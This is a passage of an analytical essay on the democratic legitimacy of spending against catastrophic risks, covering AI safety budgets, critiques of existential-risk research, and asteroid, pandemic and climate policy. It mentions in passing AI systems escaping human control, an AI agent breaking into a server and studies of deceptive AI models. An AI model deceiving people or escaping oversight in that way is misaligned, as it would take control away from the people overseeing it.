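For AI alone, the margin is much wider. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion of their budget for AI safety and governance. By the same method, that sum would be worth spending if it prevented a global catastrophe in one decade out of about 52,000. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate for AI is wildly exaggerated could still accept an effect that small, provided that the work lowers the risk at all. But a sceptic who thinks safety research mostly helps companies build powerful AI sooner would not accept it.

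A favourable cost-benefit result also doesn't show that the public has authorised the spending. Agencies infer the value of a statistical life partly from the wages of people in dangerous jobs, but a roofer who wants extra pay for the risk of falling has not agreed to pay taxes for AI research. The total also leaves out who pays. The package costs about $1,200 per American over the decade, which would matter much more to a poor family than to a millionaire.

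The calculation does show that a government can take catastrophic risk seriously without putting it first. It can fund every program whose benefits exceed its costs, so it can fund AI safety alongside fraud prevention and health care. Premise 3 then applies only if funding AI safety takes money from the public's higher priorities.

### How much longtermists may ask for

Shulman and Thornley sympathise with longtermism but set a limit on it. There could be so many future lives that, if they count for as much as present ones, even a minuscule reduction in extinction risk would justify enormous sacrifices. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies whose residents would restart civilisation after a disaster. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could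 adopt and maintain it.

Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, but the extra spending could not exceed what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe. Longtermists may try to persuade people to give more, but they should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than people are willing to pay. If they do, Shulman and Thornley warn, the public has reason to fear what longtermists would do with power.

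They think little safety would be lost, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and each further measure achieves less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving one of these chances cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

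Longtermists can rightly reply that their view never demanded such sacrifices, since one can value future lives and still strictly limit what a government may take from the living. But an official can't work out from this how much to spend, while cost-benefit analysis at least gives a figure. A bigger weakness is that "acceptable" here means politically sustainable. A government might sustain a policy for decades because voters never noticed it, and that would not make the policy legitimate.

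### Who gets to define the danger?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres for existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they published a critique of their own field in December 2021. In the later book version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that a small group with unusual values has defined which risks matter, and that this is undemocratic and dangerous.

They call the group's outlook the *techno-utopian approach*. It holds that we should maximise the total amount of well-being in the universe, that technologically enhanced successors to humans could have far more of it, and that protecting this future is an overwhelming duty. Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk reflects these beliefs. It counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable human life without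 it could qualify, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, whose members favour enhancing humans through technology, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Yet philanthropists have given the field hundreds of millions of dollars, and its ideas have reached the United Nations and a British prime minister. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine the field's policy recommendations and a wider public to approve them.

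Cremer and Kemp's argument is strongest where the definition of the danger depends on a vision of the ideal future. A government that treated slower technological progress as a catastrophe would impose values that most of its citizens have never considered. The argument is much weaker against work to prevent mass death. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't depend on any premise about posthumans or future generations.

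Whether a group's unrepresentativeness matters also depends on what the group does. Seismologists don't represent the public either, but people object only when they start deciding who has to leave their homes. Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply and answer that researchers in the field deliberately seek political influence. That is a good reason to scrutinise their influence on policy, but not to make a university study of deceptive AI models wait for an assembly's approval.

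Cremer and Kemp also argue that democratic decisions would be better, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers beat more able but less diverse groups. Such results depend on how competent the members are, as an older theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet shows. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is 40 per cent, that falls to about 2 per cent. Scope insensitivity could push most people's judgement of extinction in the same wrong direction. But experts can share a bias too, especially if they come from the same few universities and depend on the same funders.

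In the most worrying part of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction could justify more extreme emergency measures than past threats have. The United States passed the Patriot Act, with its sweeping surveillance and detention powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war led the country to give one person the power to launch its missiles. Cremer and Kemp point to Bostrom's discussion of fitting everyone with a device that records them continuously, to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. Bostrom presented this as a response to a hypothetical situation and warned that despots could abuse it, but a frightened government might overlook the warning.

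Some political theorists think that emergencies change what is legitimate. Ross Mittiga argued in 2022 that a severe enough climate crisis could legitimise measures that would normally count as authoritarian. That view may be right for a flood or an epidemic, but an AI emergency would have no natural end, because the danger would last as long as people knew how to build the technology. A government's emergency powers could therefore become permanent.

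Cremer and Kemp expect citizens to be more cautious than their governments, and nothing here supports the claim that the public wants AI left unregulated. They criticise the field for recommending research on safe advanced AI instead of delaying AI or putting it under democratic control. Their objection to a small group deciding which risks everyone should face applies as much to the companies that build advanced AI as to the people who warn about it.

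### Five tests

The theories differ on where legitimacy comes from, but each supports asking at least one of the following questions about a real case. An institution needs better answers the more power it has to compel people.

- *Authorisation.* Did elected representatives approve the work and define its task? Private research doesn't need this.
- *Openness to challenge.* Can critics see the evidence and the value judgements behind a decision, object to them and get an answer? If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, can independent reviewers see it?
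- *Fair distribution of costs.* Who pays, who loses a job or waits longer for a medicine, and did anyone speak for them, including people in other countries?
- *Revocability.* Can a later majority change or end the arrangement by ordinary means, and do emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them?
- *Results.* Can outsiders check whether the work is reducing the danger, and will somebody stop it if it isn't?

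## How did asteroid defence and pandemic preparedness get public money?

The US federal government has paid for work on asteroid defence and pandemic preparedness for decades, although few Americans have ever voted because of asteroids, and few voted because of pandemics before 2020. The two histories show that a programme against a rare disaster can win legal authority and a budget without ranking high among voters' concerns, and that it can then easily lose momentum.

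### A legal target for finding asteroids

In 1989 an asteroid now called Asclepius passed close to the Earth, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter. In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least 1 km across within ten years (*NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*). Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's, and an impact by one of that size could disrupt the global climate. By 2009 NASA was close to the goal (National Academies, *Defending Planet Earth*, 2010).

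In December 2004 astronomers briefly gave a newly found asteroid, Apophis, an almost 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. They soon ruled out an impact that year, but a year after the scare Congress passed a law that gave NASA the harder goal of finding smaller objects. The law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, required NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres across, big enough to devastate a region, by the end of 2020.

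Dreier (2023), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, argues that these policies were responses to the near misses and the collision on Jupiter. The policies did follow those events, but the timing alone is weak evidence because asteroids pass close to the Earth so often that almost any law would follow a near miss.

The money took longer to arrive than the laws did. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* puts spending on asteroid defence at $4 million a year in the early 2000s, compared with about $200 million two decades later. Much of the growth came from DART, a mission to knock an asteroid off course. The laboratory that managed DART was finishing a probe to the Sun in 2017 and had no other planetary mission of its own planned. DART gave it one and roughly tripled the asteroid defence budget, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary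 Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. The society campaigns for asteroid defence, so it has good reason to study what brings in funding. If its account is right, the laboratory's need for work did more to increase the budget than public alarm did.

In September 2022, the DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and poses no threat to Earth. The crash, the first test of a way to deflect an asteroid, shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour.

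### The missed deadline

The search for asteroids had gone less well. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent of the objects of 140 metres or more, up from 24 per cent in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The astronomer Amy Mainzer, who leads the project for a new asteroid-finding space telescope, NEO Surveyor, told Congress that the search had lagged because nobody had yet deployed telescopes sensitive enough to spot faint, distant asteroids in sufficient numbers (*Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, 2025).

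Nobody had done so largely because of money. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports that in March 2022 NASA proposed delaying NEO Surveyor by two years. That August, Congress told the agency to continue the project and not to let overruns on other missions delay it. But even with a numerical target and a date set in law, the project received $90 million for fiscal 2023 instead of the $174.2 million NASA had projected it would need. Its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028.

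Meanwhile a smaller asteroid tested the warning system. In January 2025 the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent, the level at which NASA must alert the rest of the government. The chance rose to about 3 per cent in February, then fell to almost nothing.

Good measurements often make the estimated chance of an asteroid impact rise and then fall to zero, a pattern that looks like a mistake. Suppose early observations show only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.28 million km long. The Earth is about 12,800 km across and lies on that line, so if all positions are equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.2 per cent. If a few more nights of observation shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops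 to zero.

The alert was still recent when the White House proposed its budget for fiscal 2026. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows planetary science falling by almost a third from its 2024 level, from $2,764 million to $1,891 million, while asteroid defence rose slightly, from $297 million to $304 million. Congress rejected the broader cuts to science, but the White House proposed many of them again for 2027, according to *Deja vu*. The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* notes that the 2027 proposal again spared the telescope.

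In October 2026 NASA (2026) reported that NEO Surveyor's sunshade was ready. The agency is preparing for a launch in 2027, according to TribLive. The telescope should then need 10 to 12 years to complete the survey, so NASA would reach its 2020 goal in the late 2030s. Most of the spending on asteroid defence pays for building this one telescope, so under the 2026 plan it would drop from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028.

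### A top priority for NASA, which is not a top priority

The Inspector General's report cites a poll as proof that asteroid defence is popular. In 2023, 60 per cent of Americans said that monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA. It ranked first of nine tasks in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of Space*, ahead of monitoring the climate (50 per cent) and sending astronauts to the Moon (12 per cent) or Mars (11 per cent). Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans agreed. In 2018, 62 per cent said the same of monitoring asteroids, one point behind the climate, according to Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023).

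But respondents were rating priorities "for NASA's space efforts", on the assumption that NASA would have money to spend. Dana, the imaginary nurse, could call asteroids a top priority for NASA and still want Congress to halve the agency's budget and spend the savings on clinics. She could also call all nine tasks top priorities, because respondents rated each one separately. We can therefore learn a good deal from the result about what people think NASA is for, but almost nothing about where they rank asteroids among the country's problems.

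Pollsters often ask people to rank AI against national issues such as prices and health care. It would be fairer to ask what a government institute for testing AI should work on first, and catastrophic risk might rank much higher on that question. Even then, the asteroid programme might still have an advantage, because Americans rank asteroid monitoring at or near the top of space priorities but put extinction and rogue AI near the bottom of lists of AI harms.

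### Voters pay for the cure

Asteroid impacts are too rare to show whether politicians gain anything by preventing disasters, but floods and storms are common enough. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied about 3,100 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They added up what the federal government spent in each county over the three years before an election, separating *relief*, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from *preparedness*, such as flood control. They combined these totals with records of disaster damage and votes.

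Florida has more hurricanes than Ohio and votes differently for many other reasons, so a simple comparison between counties would mislead. Healy and Malhotra instead looked at how the vote changed within each county as spending changed, after removing national swings. In simplified form, their model was

vote for the president's party = county + year + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote

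Spending is measured as the logarithm of dollars per person, so each additional dollar has a smaller estimated effect. The estimated effect of relief spending, b, was clearly positive. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending, c, was close to zero, so preparedness won no detectable votes.

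Prevention nevertheless saved a lot of money. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending $670 million over two cycles, so

Damage avoided: 0.00105 × $47 billion ≈ $49.4 million

Extra spending: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

Saving per dollar: 49.4 ÷ 6.7 ≈ $7.37

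A levee goes on protecting people after the next election, but it decays, and money spent on it could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent decay a year, or about 17 and 26 per cent over four years:

Total saving per dollar: $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The figure is less precise than it looks. The standard error of the 0.105 estimate gives a 95 per cent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle's savings alone, though even the low end means that prevention paid for itself. The figure is also an average for past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably save less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first. These results don't show how much a dollar spent on preventing an unprecedented catastrophe would save.

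Relief spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. The researchers' explanation is that voters may be grateful for a cheque rather than indifferent to prevention, which makes the public look less foolish than the headline finding does. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether people would reward a politician who paid to raise their house above flood level.

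Whatever the reason, politicians have a clear incentive to favour relief over preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. A major disaster can temporarily increase support for preparedness. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, although experts had been warning about California's levees before the storm. Late that year, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent called hurricane protection the top concern. The questions differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

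### Pandemics and the cycle of alarm and neglect

Money for pandemic preparedness follows the same pattern on a much larger scale. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress greatly expanded emergency grants to state and local health departments. It provided about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006 in response to fear of bird flu, and $5.4 billion in 2014 in response to Ebola. Between alarms, the regular grants shrank. The government handed out some 85 million N95 masks from its stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced most of them.

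| Period | US federal money, not adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|
| 2002 | About $940 million for emergency grants to health departments |
| 2020, before COVID-19 | $675 million for the same grants |
| 2020–21 | About $4.6 trillion approved for the COVID-19 response and economic relief |
| September 2021 | White House proposes $65 billion for preparedness over 7–10 years; Congress never funds the plan in full |
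| March 2025 | Health department moves to cancel over $11 billion in pandemic-era grants |

After inflation, the grants to health departments had lost about half their value by the time COVID-19 arrived. The $4.6 trillion in federal pandemic funding that followed would have paid for those grants at their 2020 level for nearly 7,000 years. That doesn't mean better preparation would have saved the whole sum, since no health department could have kept the virus out. Most of the money was relief, including direct payments to households, and the Treasury printed President Trump's name on the paper cheques. Healy and Malhotra's study suggests that voters reward presidents for relief spending, which is a reason a president might want his name on the cheques, although Trump lost the 2020 election.

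COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but that experience was not enough to create lasting support for prevention. It also turned many people against the institutions responsible for prevention. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who rated public health officials' response as good or excellent fell from 79 per cent in March 2020 to about half in 2022. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws limiting public health powers. In August 2025 the federal health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although the technology had produced the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

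In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation. In the committee vote, 124 countries were in favour, none were against and 11 abstained. The agreement is meant to give scientists faster access to samples of dangerous pathogens and poorer countries a fairer share of vaccines. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20 per cent of their production for the World Health Organization, at least half of it as a donation.

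Negotiators left the details of this exchange to an annex, which they aimed to complete by May 2026. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so it was still not in force in late 2026. The United States had left the WHO in January 2026. Opponents had warned that the agreement would let the WHO impose lockdowns, although its text explicitly rules out any WHO power to order lockdowns or require vaccination.

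### How the two programmes fare on legitimacy

Asteroid defence has about as clear an authorisation as a public programme can have. The House Science Committee's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) recommended the survey bill without amendment, and Congress set a measurable task. Authorisation for pandemic measures is more mixed. Legislatures approved preparedness budgets, but approving advance vaccine purchases does not imply approving a year-long school closure. Governors and health officers closed schools and businesses under broad emergency powers that few voters had thought about.

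Both programmes allow *challenge*, though it works much better for asteroids. Astronomers send their observations to a public central archive, so rival teams can check one another's orbit calculations. Politicians can question the programme too. The House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025) set the agenda for a subcommittee hearing in May 2025 on the programme's progress and gaps. Some representatives there worried about the proposed cuts to NASA, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. In 2020, by contrast, health officials had to act before the evidence was available. American officials first told the public not to buy masks, then in April recommended wearing face coverings. Courts did provide a check, but when the Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on religious services that November, the limits had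 already been in place for weeks.

The burdens differ even more. Asteroid defence costs each American about 90 cents a year and doesn't require anyone to stay at home. Pandemic restrictions fell hardest on children, people who lived alone and workers who couldn't work from home. Vaccines went first to the countries that could pay, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

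American lockdowns proved *revocable*. Restrictions ended and state legislatures took powers away from health officials, so Cremer and Kemp's fear that emergency powers become permanent did not come true in this case. Part of the danger turned out instead to be that voters and politicians angry about a past emergency would weaken the defences against the next. Asteroid defence is also easy to revoke because it depends on each year's budget. That keeps it accountable, but it also delayed the telescope and raised its cost.

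*Results* are easiest to judge for asteroids. Outsiders can see that NASA has found 45 per cent of the larger objects, short of its 90 per cent target, and telescopes on the ground measured DART's effect. Pandemic preparedness is much harder to measure in advance. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best prepared country. The country authorised a Covid-19 vaccine within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but its death rate was among the highest of any rich country. An index can include laboratories and plans but miss whether people will trust the officials who carry out those plans.

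### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some AI safety work could look quite like the asteroid survey. A legislature could tell a public body to test every large model for a specified dangerous ability and publish how many it had tested. But the body could not calculate the chance of losing control of AI as astronomers calculate the chance of an impact from an asteroid's orbit. Competent astronomers with the same observations will get almost the same answer, whereas leading AI researchers can read the same papers and disagree by a factor of thousands, with no equivalent of a few more nights of observation to settle the question.

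People can also see the damage that smaller asteroids do. In 2013 an object 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly through broken glass. People could infer without any theory that a larger one would be worse. An AI agent breaking into a server is some evidence about loss of control, but people can reasonably dispute whether the break-in is a small version of a takeover or only a security failure.

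People could deliberately cause an AI disaster, as they could a pandemic, and a serious response to either would probably restrict what others may do. The two dangers also overlap, because a terrorist could make a virus with an AI model's advice. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would help against that virus as much as against one that came from a bat, so someone who thinks fears about AI are nonsense could still vote for it. This makes such monitoring the easiest kind of catastrophic-risk work to defend politically, although it does nothing about an AI system that escapes human control.

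Most people alive remember COVID-19 and don't need persuading that pandemics happen, but the public has no comparable experience of an AI disaster. Even if one occurred, the American record after 2021 suggests that it might produce only a burst of relief spending and a few years of attention, followed by anger at whoever imposed the restrictions.

The biggest difference between AI and these two hazards is who profits from the risk. No company creates the risk of an asteroid strike. Livestock farming can help new strains of flu emerge, and some laboratories alter dangerous viruses for research, but no large industry earns its money by making pandemics more likely. AI companies, however, sell the capabilities that worry safety researchers. For example, a model that is better at biology is more useful to a drug company and potentially more useful to a terrorist.

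The laboratory behind DART wanted the government to spend more on prevention, and no industry lobbied against it, so broad but shallow public support was enough. A law that slows the release of AI models takes revenue from firms that can afford lobbyists, and delays products that customers want. Shallow support may not be enough to overcome that opposition. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about how dangerous their models are, whereas NASA could study asteroids without anyone's permission. In this respect, fossil fuels are a much closer precedent than asteroids or viruses.

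## What does climate policy show about acting on the worst tail of a risk?

Voters notice the cost of climate policy because it makes petrol, heating and flights more expensive, whereas few notice what they pay for asteroid defence. Climate is also where economists have argued hardest about how much a small chance of disaster should drive policy.

### A race between probability and damage

Nobody knows exactly how much the Earth would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. That looks too high, since the IPCC's wider range implies only about a 5 per cent chance of more than 5°C. Still, warming far above 3°C remains possible.

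The economist Martin Weitzman (2011) showed in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* how much depends on the shape of this upper end, or tail. He compared two probability curves that both give an even chance of at least 3°C of warming and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C, roughly the IPCC's 2007 estimate.

| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
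| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

On the fat-tailed curve, the probability falls to about an eighth each time the warming doubles, while on the thin-tailed curve it falls by an ever larger factor. If the harm grows more than eightfold with each doubling, then on the fat-tailed curve each doubling adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total has no limit.

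Weitzman suspected that the tail was fat because data are scarcest there. Scientists can learn a good deal about moderate warming from past observations but very little about warming of 10°C, so the probabilities at the far end are uncertain, and allowing for that uncertainty fattens the tail. He had turned this idea into a "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under its assumptions, the expected loss is infinite, and society should be willing to give up everything it produces to avoid the danger.

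### One case in twenty

The tail can dominate the expected loss even when nothing in the calculation is infinite. The example below takes its damages from *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2010), which compares a standard damage formula with a harsher one. Under the harsher formula, 6°C of warming is equivalent to people losing half their income, and 12°C is equivalent to losing 99 per cent of it. The probabilities roughly summarise the fat-tailed curve, on which 8°C is near the middle of the worst 5 per cent of cases.

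Losing $10,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so the example measures harm in halvings of income. Falling from $40,000 to $20,000 counts the same as falling from $20,000 to $10,000:

harm = log₂(1 ÷ share of income left)

| Warming | Probability | Income lost, harsh formula | Share of expected harm | Income lost, standard formula | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 80% | 3% | 14% | 2% | 50% |
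| 5°C | 15% | 25% | 25% | 6% | 29% |
| 8°C | 5% | 87% | 60% | 13% | 21% |

With the harsh formula, the expected harm is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.42 + 0.05 × 2.94 ≈ 0.24 halvings

The last term covers only 5 per cent of cases but makes up 60 per cent of the total. With the standard formula, those cases carry about a fifth of the harm. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, the economist John Quiggin (2018) estimates that the worst 5 per cent of cases account for around half or more of the expected welfare loss. He adds that most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are also less than 5 per cent likely in a given year.

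At these temperatures, both formulas are guesses. Weitzman admits that his is, and notes that the standard one was meant only for a few degrees of warming. The standard formula implies that 12°C of warming would cost people 26 per cent of their income. With about that much warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could at times kill a person within about six hours.

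### Nordhaus's reply

The standard formula comes from William Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a response to the dismal theorem. Nordhaus asks whether the best policy approaches a fixed level as planners consider ever rarer events. Suppose that planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years means building at least 100 metres from a fault. If planning for the worst in 1,000 and then 10,000 years raises the distance to 130 and 135 metres, rarer events change the policy, but the distance approaches a limit. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. He calls it strong tail dominance if the distance instead rises to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and keeps rising without limit.

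He thought strong dominance rested on assumptions that no society would accept. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, the theorem's formula would justify paying it, however tiny the chance of impact. From Antarctic ice cores, he also estimated that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Finally, he looked at economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and found that the worst ones were too rare to make the expected loss infinite. This last argument is the weakest, because a collapsing country can get help from countries that are doing better, which would be impossible in a global collapse.

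Nordhaus was right about infinity, but assuming that warming cannot exceed 12°C would not change the example above, whose worst case is 8°C. Weitzman replied that cutting off the tail replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where one cuts. He compared the choice to hearing two equally credible advisers disagree about whether a house needs fire insurance. Tossing a coin would be foolish, because wrongly going without insurance is much worse than buying it unnecessarily.

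The economists Weitzman and Nordhaus agreed that tail risks deserve attention. Both included AI in their lists of other possible catastrophes, Weitzman as "runaway rogue computers" and Nordhaus as "robotic enslavement".

### Governments argued from averages

Little of this shaped the public case for climate policy. In 2010 the US government put a price on the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, to use in judging regulations. Its central figure was $21, an average over many model runs. It also published a figure of $65, which only the worst 5 per cent of runs exceeded. President Biden's main climate law, passed in 2022, was called the Inflation Reduction Act, and its supporters talked a great deal about jobs and energy bills.

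Politicians do describe climate change as catastrophic. The UN secretary-general, for example, has called it an "existential threat". Yet Kemp and colleagues found that none of the IPCC's 14 special reports was about catastrophic climate change, and that the panel's coverage had shifted towards warming of 2°C and below.

Governments could argue for climate policy without mentioning the worst case because the same measures reduce both average warming and the chance of extreme warming. On Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 lowers median warming from 4 to 2.5°C and the chance of at least 10°C from 3.2 to 0.8 per cent. A voter who supports a wind farm for cleaner air also helps reduce the risk of extreme warming.

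### Should scientists study the worst cases?

Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to investigate whether climate change could cause worldwide collapse or even extinction, and asked the IPCC for a special report on it. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that such outcomes deserve study. But they argued that extreme scenarios already get a lot of attention in science and public debate, and that talk of calamity has been used to justify despotism and rash policies.

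In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues pointed out that studying a high-emissions scenario is not the same as studying how societies break down. Catastrophe could arise at any of five stages, from emissions to the way people respond. If each stage had a 99 per cent chance of going acceptably and the stages were independent, the chance of catastrophe at one or more stages would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. But the 99 per cent figure is invented, and using 99.9 per cent instead lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 0.5 per cent.

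Other critics, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga, feared in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022) that the agenda would make people feel hopeless, and wanted communities to take part in the research. According to Kemp and colleagues' *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), the legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig were willing to develop some responses undemocratically, including forced relocation. Kemp, who had already criticised his own field in *Democratising Risk*, rejected this and called for deliberation among citizens. The exchange suggests that Burgess and colleagues' fear of despotic policies had some basis, but that is a reason to control what governments do with the research rather than to stop it.

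### Wide support and a low rank

Climate change has the same mixed standing with voters as AI. In January 2023, 37 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that it should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which placed it 17th of 21 issues. Yet about two-thirds supported steps to make the country carbon neutral by 2050.

Support looks even broader worldwide. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more, according to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*. But on average, people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give 1 per cent, and Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country.

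This pessimism could hold back action, since people contribute more readily when they expect others to. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point increase in willingness to give. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people also tend to assume that others are like themselves, so their own willingness probably influences their guess too.

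People also find it easier to tell an interviewer they support climate action than to pay for it. In a 2018 American poll, 57 per cent said they would accept an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to combat climate change, but only 23 per cent would accept $40, which was less than 1 per cent of a typical household's income. Voters in Washington, one of the greener states, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, the second after oil companies spent heavily against it. The legislature then made polluters buy permits and spent the money on public transport and other programmes. In 2024 about 62 per cent of voters chose to keep that law. They may have liked what it funded, or been less willing to abolish an existing programme than to reject a new one.

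### The end of the month

France shows what can happen when the cost falls on people who can't avoid it. Its carbon tax rose from €7 a tonne in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, and the next rise, due in January 2019, was part of a plan to add 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel. A French counterpart of Dana, a nurse who drives 20,000 km a year between rural patients, would use 1,200 litres of diesel. The plan would have cost her €78 a year, on top of earlier increases and a jump in the oil price. A richer Parisian who took the metro would have paid nothing extra at the pump. The government had also just replaced the wealth tax with a narrower tax on property.

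On 17 November 2018 nearly 300,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads across France to protest a planned carbon tax increase. They complained that elites talked about the end of the world while they themselves worried about making their money last to the end of the month. In early December the government cancelled the increase, and the tax stayed at its 2018 level for years.

Giving the money back is an obvious remedy, but people have to believe they will gain from it. Soon after the protests, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked French people about a carbon tax that would return its revenue in equal payments to every adult. Most respondents rejected it, and few thought their household would gain, although most households would have. Canada paid rebates of this kind for years, but its carbon tax remained so unpopular that in 2025 a new prime minister from the party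 that had introduced it dropped the consumer charge.

### Three assemblies

After the protests, President Macron asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how France could cut its emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They made 149 proposals in June 2020, and didn't ask for a higher carbon tax. Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without a filter", but he rejected three and let ministers and parliament weaken others. For example, the citizens wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

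Ireland's citizens' assembly led to more policy change, although it had promised less. In 2017 its 99 members approved 13 climate recommendations, each by at least 80 per cent, and 80 per cent said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. After a parliamentary committee worked through the recommendations, the government legislated for binding carbon budgets and a carbon tax that rises each year to €100 a tonne by 2030. Part of the tax revenue goes to poorer households and home insulation. The government did not adopt the assembly's proposed tax on farm emissions, and Ireland is still far from on track to meet its 2030 target.

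In the United Kingdom, six committees of the House of Commons convened 108 citizens in 2020, but the government had not committed to act on their advice. Four-fifths of those who considered air travel wanted taxes that rise as people fly more often and further. The government instead halved the tax on domestic flights.

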